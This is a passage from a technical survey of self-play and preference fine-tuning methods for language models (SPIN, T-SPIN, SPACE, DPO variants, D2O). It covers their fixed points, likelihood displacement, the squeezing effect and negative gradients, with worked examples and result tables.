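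The reference answer to a question about the economy of Horsham, another English town, says that it has no access to recent data and refers the reader to official statistics. By the third round, the model's answer also begins by saying that it lacks recent data, but then cites growth forecasts to a tenth of a percent from a supposed 2019 report. Training also corrects some real errors. Given a text that mentions two different addresses in Bonn, the original model says they are the same place, but from the second round on the model says they are different.

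### The fixed point and the ceiling

Chen and colleagues prove that once a model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers, further training cannot lower the SPIN loss. At that point, for any two answers a and b, a is chosen over b as often as b is chosen over a. If training raises the reward of a to 1 above that of b, the loss is 0.31 when a is chosen and 1.31 when b is chosen, for a total of 1.63. If the model stays unchanged, the reward gap is 0 and the total is only 1.39.

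This also limits how well the method can perform, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the capital-of-Australia example, the model would end up with the same 5% error rate as the demonstrators, as would a fully trained GAN.

How the model gets there depends on λ. For pairs that contain one demonstration and one sample from q, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward is log(p/q) plus a constant, where p is the demonstrators' distribution. SPIN's reward is λ log(π/q). Setting the two equal and solving for π gives

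π(y|x) is proportional to q(y|x) × (p(y|x)/q(y|x))^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the new model equals p after one round. A smaller λ raises the ratio to a higher power, so the model overshoots p. With λ = 1/2, the weights for A (correct, demonstrators' style), B (correct, model's style) and C (wrong) are 0.20 × 4² = 3.2, 0.50 × 0.3² = 0.045 and 0.30 × 0.167² = 0.008. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are about 0.98, 0.01 and 0.003, compared with the demonstrators' probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

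The next round starts from a model that writes A too often and B and C too rarely. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C if every round reached the exact minimum of its loss.

| λ | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.24 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.003 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| 0.1 | almost always A | almost always C |

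Each exact round multiplies log(q/p), the model's deviation from the demonstrators, by 1 − 1/λ, apart from an additive constant. The deviation therefore shrinks only if λ is greater than 1/2. With λ = 1/2, the second round brings back the original model, so training would alternate between the same two models forever. Chen and colleagues conclude from the update rule that SPIN naturally converges to the data, but for exact updates this is true only when λ > 1/2.

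The experiments used λ = 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the last. At λ = 0.1, the exact rule multiplies the deviation by −9, and the model in the example would answer "Sydney" almost every time after two rounds. This did not happen in the experiments, presumably because training stopped long before the minimum. Each round made two passes over the data with a very low learning rate, and each prompt had only one reference answer. The learning rate and the number of passes therefore probably affected how far the model moved more than λ did. The formula does explain the larger λ in the last round, when the model is close to the data and should take smaller steps.

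The ceiling applies to the fixed point, but models from earlier rounds can exceed it. After one exact round with λ = 1/2, the model in the example is right more often than the demonstrators because it overshoots toward an answer that happens to be correct.

### When the two answers coincide

Other groups have found SPIN unstable over several rounds. In Zeng and colleagues' run, described earlier, the MT-Bench score collapsed in the second round. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace the instability to pairs in which the model's answer is identical to the reference answer. The loss on such a pair is the same for every policy, so the pair does nothing to keep the model from drifting.

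This is compatible with the proof that the SPIN loss keeps a converged model where it is, because a model can match the demonstrators' distribution without giving the same answer as they do in every pair. If the model in the running example matched the demonstrators, about two-thirds of its pairs would contain the same answer twice and put no constraint on it. The remaining third would contain different answers, in both orders equally often, and would still penalize any change.

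Long answers almost never match word for word, so constant losses can't be the only problem with a dataset like UltraChat. A more likely problem is that each prompt has only one reference answer. Suppose the model has become as good as the demonstrators, and its sample b differs from the reference answer a. With unlimited data, the reverse pair, with b preferred to a, would appear equally often, and the two pairs' effects would cancel. The actual dataset contains only the pair with a preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the model makes a more likely and b less likely, although neither is better.

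### Adding an older answer

Wang, Sun and colleagues' remedy, T-SPIN, adds a third answer to each pair, which the original model wrote before any self-play. The loss on a reference answer y, a current sample y′ and an original sample y₀ is

−log sigmoid(α log π(y) − α log π(y′)) − β log sigmoid(α log π(y′) − α log π(y₀))

The first term ranks the reference answer above the current sample. The second ranks the current sample above the original one, so the model still has something to learn when y and y′ are the same. This adds a second presumption, that the newer model writes better answers than the older one. Nobody checks this either, and the label is wrong if a round of training has made the model worse.

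T-SPIN also drops the reference model from the reward, so the reward is α log π instead of λ log(π/q). Wang, Sun and colleagues made this change because a higher implicit reward doesn't always mean a higher probability. In the second round of their SPIN run, the reference answer had the higher reward but the lower probability in nearly half of the pairs.

But such a mismatch can be correct. Suppose a model writes B 70% of the time and C 10% of the time, and training should bring these down to the demonstrators' rates of 15% and 5%. The model's implicit reward should then be higher for C than for B, because C's probability has to fall by a smaller proportion, even though B should remain more likely.

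Without the reference model, optimizing the first term alone no longer leads to the demonstrators' distribution. With α = 1, the value used in the experiments, the term's exact optimum is proportional to p/q, which gives about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.04 in the running example. If the model already matched the demonstrators, p/q would be 1 for every answer, and the optimum would make all answers equally likely. The support for T-SPIN therefore comes from its experimental results.

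Wang, Sun and colleagues trained the same Zephyr model with SPIN and T-SPIN on 50,000 UltraChat answers and averaged its scores on ten tests. The starting model scored 38.56. SPIN peaked at 41.14 in its third round and fell to 40.62 by its fifth, while T-SPIN rose in every round and ended at 43.47. Supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 UltraChat answers gave 42.01.

A version of T-SPIN with neither the older answers nor a reference model ended at 41.79. By that measure, the older answers account for about 1.7 points of the 2.9-point difference between T-SPIN and SPIN, and the change in reward accounts for the rest. Most of T-SPIN's improvement over the starting model came from GSM8K and from IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where the score rose from 3 to 31.

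### Scoring each answer separately

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, keep the reference model and give up the comparison. Their loss is the one from noise-contrastive estimation, with the current model q as the noise. With equal numbers of reference answers and samples, it is

−log sigmoid(log(π(y)/q(y))) − log sigmoid(−log(π(y′)/q(y′)))

The first term raises the reference answer's reward, and the second independently lowers the sample's. If the two answers are identical, the terms oppose each other, and the loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the model leaves the answer's probability unchanged. It rises to 1.63 if the model makes the answer 2.7 times as likely. An identical pair therefore penalizes changes to that answer's probability, whereas under SPIN it has no effect.

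Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, SPACE's loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrators' distribution, and that a model that reaches this distribution stays there. The loss has no λ, so its exact optimum doesn't overshoot the distribution. SPIN's loss also allows the probability of the reference answer to fall, as long as the probability of the model's own sample falls faster (likelihood displacement). In their experiments, the reward for reference answers fell under SPIN and rose under SPACE.

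The method resembles Goodfellow's self-contrastive estimation, but it copies the model once per round instead of before every step. At the start of a round, its expected update is the same as in self-contrastive estimation, half a maximum-likelihood step. The negatives affect the expected update only once the model π has moved away from its copy q. They then penalize answers whose probability has grown too much and stop pushing down those whose probability has already fallen.

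Starting from Mistral-7B, which had not been fine-tuned on UltraChat, SPACE raised the average score on ten tests from 48.42 to 52.43 over five rounds. SPIN peaked at 49.33 and ended at 48.57.

| Method and starting model | Start | SPIN's best round | SPIN's last round | New method's last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 41.14 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 | 52.43 |

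We can't tell from these rows which repair is better, because the starting models and some of the tests differ. SPIN also looks weaker here than in Chen and colleagues' results, partly because the T-SPIN comparison leaves out TruthfulQA, which accounted for over a third of SPIN's original gain.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise using as many noise samples as the computer can handle, but extra samples helped SPACE only at first. With three samples per reference answer instead of one, it scored 51.25 instead of 50.18 after the first round. By the third round, both versions scored 51.83. A round took about 11 hours with three samples and 4 hours with one. Seven samples took 18 hours and did no better than three.

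### Discriminative fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also add negatives without self-play. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The right answer and a wrong one can differ only in the last token, so training on the right answer also makes every other token of the wrong one more likely.

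Their method, *discriminative fine-tuning*, treats the task as classification, with every possible text as a class. The model has to give the reference answer a higher score than all other texts. When the score is the answer's log-probability, the loss is

−log π(y|x) + τ log(sum of π(y′|x)^(1/τ) over all answers y′)

The first term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. The second is meant to push down potentially bad answers, but how it does so depends on the temperature τ. With τ = 1, the sum is just the sum of all probabilities, which is 1, so the second term vanishes and only supervised fine-tuning remains. For other values, the best policy is proportional to p^τ. In the running example, τ = 2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004, and τ = 1/2 gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The method can therefore sharpen or flatten the demonstrators' distribution, but in the limit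 of unlimited data the negatives add no information about which answers are bad. (Guo and colleagues also use a version that divides each log-probability by the answer's length, for which this shortcut doesn't hold.)

Guo and colleagues estimate this sum by sampling from the model as it was before fine-tuning, with extra instructions in the prompt meant to elicit bad answers. As in guided cost learning, they divide each sample's contribution, here π(y′)^(1/τ), by the probability of drawing that sample. Asking for bad answers therefore changes how noisy the estimate is but not what the loss penalizes on average. Any good answer among the samples still counts toward the sum.

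Because the sampling model never changes, Guo and colleagues can generate all the negatives before training. They keep a running estimate of the sum for each prompt, because estimating it from a few fresh samples at a time worked much worse. They report that the method consistently beat supervised fine-tuning, matched or beat supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization, and did better than SPIN's pairwise loss.

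### How much the rejected answer matters

The methods above differ mainly in how they use the rejected answer, which raises the question of how much it contributes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the best policy for any source of chosen and rejected answers, assuming that the two are drawn independently:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × (w(y|x)/l(y|x))^(1/β)

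Here w is the probability of an answer among the chosen answers, and l is its probability among the rejected ones. SPIN's update is the special case where the rejected answers come from the reference model, so l = π₀.

They then consider sampling the rejected answers from the current policy at every step while keeping the chosen ones fixed. When β is small, the weight on every pair is close to one half, so the gradient from the policy's own samples averages to zero, for the same reason as in self-contrastive estimation. Training is then approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers plus a weak KL penalty.

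To test this, Pan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the best available answers to two sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with a fixed opponent's and adjusts for length, the starting model won 12.7% of the time. With prompts from the Open Assistant dataset, supervised fine-tuning raised this to 18.7% and DPO with fresh negatives raised it to 19.0%. With UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates were 35.8% and 37.6%. Across both datasets and five tests, DPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in nine of ten comparisons, usually by less than a point, so the negatives seem to have helped a little.

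This doesn't account for SPIN's results. The chosen answers in Pan and colleagues' experiment were new to the model, so it could learn a lot from supervised fine-tuning on them. Chen and colleagues' model had already trained on its reference answers, and a round of SPIN improved it even though more supervised fine-tuning on those answers made it worse. SPIN also keeps the same samples for a whole round, so the cancellation that Pan and colleagues describe breaks down as the policy moves away from the model that generated them.

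Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on different combinations. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

| | Open Assistant | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: best; rejected: worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Chosen: best; rejected: second-best | 19.6 | 33.6 |
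| Chosen: second-best; rejected: worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Chosen: second-worst; rejected: worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Pan and colleagues found that replacing the best chosen answer with the second-worst lowered performance by up to 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answer with the second-best lowered it by at most 2.9. In another experiment, they kept the chosen answers identical and varied only how much worse the rejected ones were, which changed the win rate by about one point. They conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most.

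The source of the rejected answers may matter more than their quality. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the UltraFeedback data on-policy, keeping the average quality of the chosen answers the same, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. This effect was larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected answers.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* shows that the choice of rejected answer can also matter a great deal when both answers come from the same model. The study drew 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. It then trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings.

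The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent when the highest-scoring answer was chosen.

| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 43.1 | 33.5 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 48.1 | 34.2 |
| Mean | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 25.9 | 19.8 |

Rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean, roughly the fifth-lowest of 200, worked better than rejecting the lowest for all four starting models. Pairs with the lowest answer also produced the lowest training loss, and the study suggests that the model overfits them, perhaps because those answers are too easy to tell apart from good ones.

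Rejecting an answer almost as good as the chosen one did much more damage, cutting the Llama model's win rate nearly in half compared with the best pairing. Pan and colleagues saw no such drop, probably because their five answers came from a mixture of sources, so the second-best could still be clearly worse than the best.

In both studies, a reward model had ranked the answers, so the chosen one always had the higher score. Neither tested what happens when the rejected answer is the better of the two. SPIN uses whatever the model samples as the rejected answer, and an ordinary sample scores near the model's mean. According to these results, such samples are acceptable as rejected answers while the reference answers are far better. As the model catches up with the reference answers, its samples score almost the same as the chosen answers, and pairs like that trained the worst models.

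## Where probability goes when a sampled answer is pushed down

Training a model to reject an answer lowers that answer's probability without specifying what the model should write instead. Because probabilities sum to one, the other answers together gain whatever the rejected one loses. The model's current probabilities and parameters determine which answers gain, and the chosen answer in the pair is not always one of them.

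### One gradient step on three answers

Suppose a weak model, asked to name the capital of Australia in one word, answers "Sydney" with probability 0.70, "Canberra" with 0.25 and "Melbourne" with 0.05. Each answer has a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. A developer rejects "Melbourne" and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the logits to lower that answer's log-probability.

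The derivative of log π(Melbourne) is 1 − π(Melbourne) with respect to Melbourne's logit and −π(k) with respect to the logit of any other answer k. A gradient step that lowers log π(Melbourne) therefore raises the other logits in proportion to their answers' current probabilities.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Change in logit | +0.70 | +0.25 | −0.95 |
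| Probability × exp(change) | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Probability after | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The weight of "Canberra" rises by 28%, but the total weight rises by 75%, so its probability falls. "Sydney" gains about 0.11 in probability, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from "Canberra", which is the correct answer and was not rejected. Rejecting "Sydney" instead would have lowered its probability to 0.58 and raised "Canberra" to 0.36 and the third answer to 0.06.

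There is a simple rule for small steps. If r is the rejected answer and S is the sum of all the squared probabilities, another answer k gains only if

π(k) > S − π(r)

Here S is 0.555. Rejecting "Melbourne" sets the threshold at 0.505, which only "Sydney" exceeds, while rejecting "Sydney" makes the threshold negative. S is also the average probability of a sampled answer, so the threshold averages zero over on-policy samples. When the rejected answer is one the model almost never writes, the threshold is close to S, and few answers exceed it.

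If "Melbourne" had started at 0.0001, with the other two answers in the same proportions as before, the step would have moved "Sydney" from 0.74 to 0.82 and "Canberra" from 0.26 to 0.18. The rejected answer would have had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the change would have been a side effect on the other two.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which in this tiny model is enough to keep its probability from falling. With "Canberra" chosen and "Melbourne" rejected, the effects of the two pushes on the logit of "Sydney" cancel, and a step of size 1 raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.25 to 0.49. A real language model has no separate logit for each whole answer. Once two answers diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly. Because answers share parameters, a push on one can also affect another.

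### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that a negative step always lowers the probability of the rejected answer and raises the probability of whichever other answer was most likely. The remaining answers tend to lose more probability when the distribution is already peaked or the rejected answer is already unlikely. Both conditions are common when a language model trains on rejected answers from another source.

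Researchers ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets, using models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text, all of which became less likely during training. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answers. The average log-probability of these token sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the average log-probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90.

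The model had shifted probability toward the responses it already gave the highest probability, which aren't necessarily the ones labeled as preferred in the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

The proposed remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The gain may come partly from the extra text used in fine-tuning, but the squeezing also became weaker, as the explanation predicts.

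At the start of training, a model's own samples are usually likely enough to avoid the worst of this effect. But SPIN keeps the samples fixed within each round while training makes them less likely, so they come to resemble rejected answers from another source.

### Likelihood displacement

A chosen answer can also lose probability because it resembles the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where preferred answers become less probable while the preference loss improves. They call it benign when the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. The risk is greater in mathematics, where *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few answers are correct.

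Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants with the same meaning, such as "yes", gained probability. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

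This happens because of how the network computes logits. It turns the prompt into a vector called a *hidden embedding*, and each token's logit is the dot product of that embedding and the token's own vector. Training on the pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so any component the two vectors share cancels.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for mildness, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−2, −1) and "Yes" at (2, 1.2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), which has no agreement component. A step in that direction raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.4 for every 2 it adds to the logit of "No". Once "Never" has become rare, any further probability that "Yes" gains is taken from "No".

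For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. An update to the token vectors at one position changes the logits at another in proportion to the dot product of their hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings over the chosen answer to get H⁺, do the same for the rejected answer to get H⁻, and define the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

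H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The first term estimates how much pushing down the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The second estimates how strongly the chosen answer's tokens reinforce each other. A higher score therefore predicts more displacement.

The team tested this prediction on sets of 512 pairs from five points along the range of scores. On UltraFeedback, higher-scoring sets consistently produced larger falls in the chosen answers' log-probability, while the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

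### When training to refuse produces compliance

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A separate model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the better one.

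For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO then pushed probability away from both, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. Training only on pairs with two compliant answers also lowered the refusal rate, so pairs with two refusals weren't the only cause.

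Keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Both answers in these pairs were on-policy, and a judge had compared them, so on-policy sampling and judging are not enough to prevent displacement when the two answers are too similar.

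Pairs of a reference answer and a model sample should be less prone to this problem at first, because the person or stronger model that wrote the reference usually writes differently from the policy. Razin and colleagues' results support this indirectly, since training on human-labelled SORRY-Bench answers from a diverse set of models caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. This advantage shrinks as the policy learns to imitate the references. Length can also matter, since longer rejected answers tend to have higher CHES scores before the adjustment. Such pairs can still have the problem, as the SPACE experiments described earlier found that SPIN lowered the reward of its reference answers.

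### Comparing on-policy and off-policy pairs

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes three related problems with DPO. The probability of rejected answers drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and the freed probability spreads to answers outside the dataset. Experiments in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also showed probability moving outside the dataset.

Yan and colleagues start their explanation from the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The gradient for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π(chosen)/π(rejected). If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the factor is 20, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

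The softmax cancels this growth before it reaches the logits, so the model's parameters don't receive an ever larger push. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal in size. Separate reward models differ from DPO in that their scores don't have to sum to one, so lowering one score doesn't free any probability for other answers. This difference is more important than the balanced gradients that Yan and colleagues give as the reason reward models avoid the problem, because DPO's gradients are just as balanced when measured on its implicit rewards.

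Yan and colleagues show the dispersion more directly in a toy model, a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. The other eight responses each started with a probability of 0.12. During 500 passes of DPO, the chosen responses first became more likely and then declined, while the two unseen responses gained. The problems became worse when the researchers lowered the starting probability of some responses to 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. The simulation exaggerates the problems, since real DPO training usually uses each pair only once or a few times.

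They then trained two Baichuan2 language models on math problems. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight samples from the model being trained. For off-policy pairs, the chosen answers were the dataset's solutions, and the rejected answers came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
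|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own sample | Own sample | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference solution | Own sample | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own sample | Weaker model's | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference solution | Weaker model's | 26.8 | 46.6 |

On the smaller model, DPO with the weaker model's answers as the rejected ones performed worse than no DPO, as one would expect if training pushed down text the policy rarely writes. The larger model's results fit this explanation less well, because its second-best result came from pairs in which it wrote neither answer.

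Yan and colleagues call the common industry practice of pairing a reference solution with the model's own wrong answer detrimental. Their averages show almost no change from the starting models, so "ineffective" would be more accurate. The comparison also varies more than the probability of the answers, since a dataset's solution may be written in a style that is hard for the model to learn from.

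### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Penalizing a model's own answers can work very well when a program has checked that they are wrong. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems using only its incorrect samples, only its correct ones, or both. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

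| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Only correct samples | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Only incorrect samples | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| PPO, with both | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, with correct samples weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Penalizing wrong answers improved first-attempt accuracy almost as much as PPO did, without reducing the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. The updates from on-policy negatives cancel on average only when training penalizes every sample equally, and here it penalized only the answers the checker marked wrong. The result therefore supports using judged negatives but doesn't show that presumed negatives would work as well.

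Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same update as in the three-answer example, and they describe this update as redistributing probability according to the model's prior knowledge. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) also derives the update but describes it as a "rich-get-richer" process that deprives rarer valid solutions of probability.

The disagreement is partly about which tokens training penalizes. Penalizing a common mistake, such as "Sydney", raises the probability of every alternative, though it still favors the likelier ones. *SPS* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which penalizing unlikely tokens concentrates probability on the dominant ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options share nearly all the probability, penalizing one of them shifts probability mainly to the others,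 so the outcome depends on whether those others are good. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the model's outputs stayed about as varied as they were originally, so squeezing does not seem to have dominated.

Pushing down wrong samples can still hold back correct samples that resemble them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, took one GRPO step on each of many math questions and measured how the probability of the correct samples changed. Many gained very little, and some lost probability. Gains were smallest on questions where the "wrong" samples were almost right, or had the right answer in the wrong format.

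Removing all the penalties made the probability of many correct answers rise several times as much, but it also lowered average test performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening the penalty only on the tokens that most reduced the probability of correct answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. According to its theorem, a penalty does more damage both when the wrong answer is unlikely and when its embeddings resemble those of a correct one.

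Discarding every similar pair would also throw away useful information. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that plausible but wrong answers to multiple-choice questions influenced learning more than other negatives.

### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The most direct remedy is to stop the chosen answer from losing probability. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

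−log sigmoid(β × (log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) − λ × max(0, log(π₀(chosen)/π(chosen)))))

DPO-Positive's penalty is zero when the chosen answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. If training halves the chosen answer's probability and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth, the difference between the two log-ratios is 1.39, so the DPO loss falls. With λ = 5, the penalty is 3.47. Subtracting it from the difference gives −2.08, so the DPO-Positive loss rises.

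Adding a supervised fine-tuning term also raises the chosen answer's probability, whether or not it has fallen. Both remedies control only that probability, so the rest can still go to bad answers. They also rely on the chosen answer being worth keeping.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, use the fine-tuning loss only where DPO is likely to do harm. They found that DPO worked worse on pairs whose answers had similar ratings. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with larger gaps and then runs supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the remaining pairs. It consistently beat DPO on three tests that use a language model as the judge. With presumed negatives, a developer would first need a judge to rate the answers, and could also use those ratings to find wrong labels.

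Another option is to weaken the push against the rejected answer. Yan and colleagues did this by giving each answer its own β and lowering the rejected answer's β. This improved poem writing, but performance fell when that β became too small. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) limits the push only when the rejected answer is already very unlikely. Going by the three-answer example, this is when the push should have the most side effects and the least benefit.

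Changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model can help too. The usual KL penalty adds up π₀ × f(π/π₀) over all answers, with f(t) = t log t. This function is lowest at t = 0.37, so it doesn't favor keeping an individual answer at its original probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if the minimum of f is at 1 or above. Meeting this condition may not be enough, but a loss designed to meet it did reduce displacement in experiments. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds a regularizer to account for answers outside the dataset, which DPO fails to do.

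### Preferring the model's own answers

*Distributional Dispreference Optimization* (D2O) reverses the usual roles by treating the model's own answers as better than answers people have labeled harmful. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Negating Negatives* because human-preferred answers in safety datasets can themselves be harmful. In two such datasets, GPT-4 favored the human-preferred answer over the rejected one only 56% and 54% of the time.

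Training on the harmful answers alone would say nothing about where their probability should go, and can ruin a model. D2O therefore compares each harmful answer with the average over several of the model's own:

−log sigmoid(β × average of log(π(own)/π₀(own)) − α × log(π(harmful)/π₀(harmful)))

The experiments averaged over 11 answers, which limited the influence of any single bad sample. The model's answers are still presumed to be better, but only better than an answer that a person has already judged to be bad.

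Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better), and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Training | Harmfulness | Wins over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| Harmful answers only | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| DPO, own answers preferred | −2.97 | 52.4% |
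| D2O | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| D2O without special instructions | 1.09 | 21.8% |

The last row shows how much D2O depends on the quality of the model's own answers. Duan and colleagues normally sampled these answers with extra instructions, including moral ones, and D2O barely reduced harmfulness without them. Even with the instructions, the model's helpfulness score fell from −11.86 to −13.17. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, adding better answers that GPT-4o had screened raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 but hardly changed harmfulness.

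## Good samples labeled as bad

As a policy improves, more of the samples labeled as negatives are actually good, making them false negatives. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) found that labeling an agent's successful episodes as negatives significantly hinders imitation. They proposed a remedy and tested it on BabyAI, a simulated world in which agents follow written instructions. But false negatives don't always make a reward wrong, because demonstrations of the same good behavior raise that behavior's score again.

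### Smaller gaps in the same order

Suppose a share a of the model's samples follows the demonstrators' distribution p, and the rest follows a distribution n of bad outputs. Then q = a × p + (1 − a) × n, and the density ratio that a classifier learns is

p/q = 1 / (a + (1 − a) × n/p)

For any a below 1, this ratio rises whenever p/n rises. The classifier therefore ranks outputs in the same order as it would if all the negatives were bad.

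The gaps between the scores do shrink. Suppose 90% of the demonstrators' answers are complete, compared with 10% of answers from the bad distribution. Then p/n is 9 for complete answers and 1/9 for incomplete ones. The last column of the table shows how often an ideal classifier can tell a demonstration from a model sample.

| Share of good samples, a | p/q, complete | p/q, incomplete | Gap in log(p/q) | Accuracy |
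|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.11 | 4.39 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.20 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 54% |

For pure imitation, the smaller gap is correct, because a policy that already behaves well 90% of the time needs only a small change. But it is also harder to learn. At a = 0.9, completeness reveals the source only 54% of the time, so a network gains more from using any incidental feature that reveals it more often. GRPO's rescaling can turn these small, noisy differences into full-sized updates.

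The shrinkage is also uneven. Since p/q can't exceed 1/a, the log-ratio can't exceed 0.69 when half of the samples are good. It has no lower limit, so an output that demonstrators almost never produce can still get a very low score. False negatives therefore shrink the score differences among good outputs more than those between good and terrible outputs.

### Good answers that demonstrators rarely write

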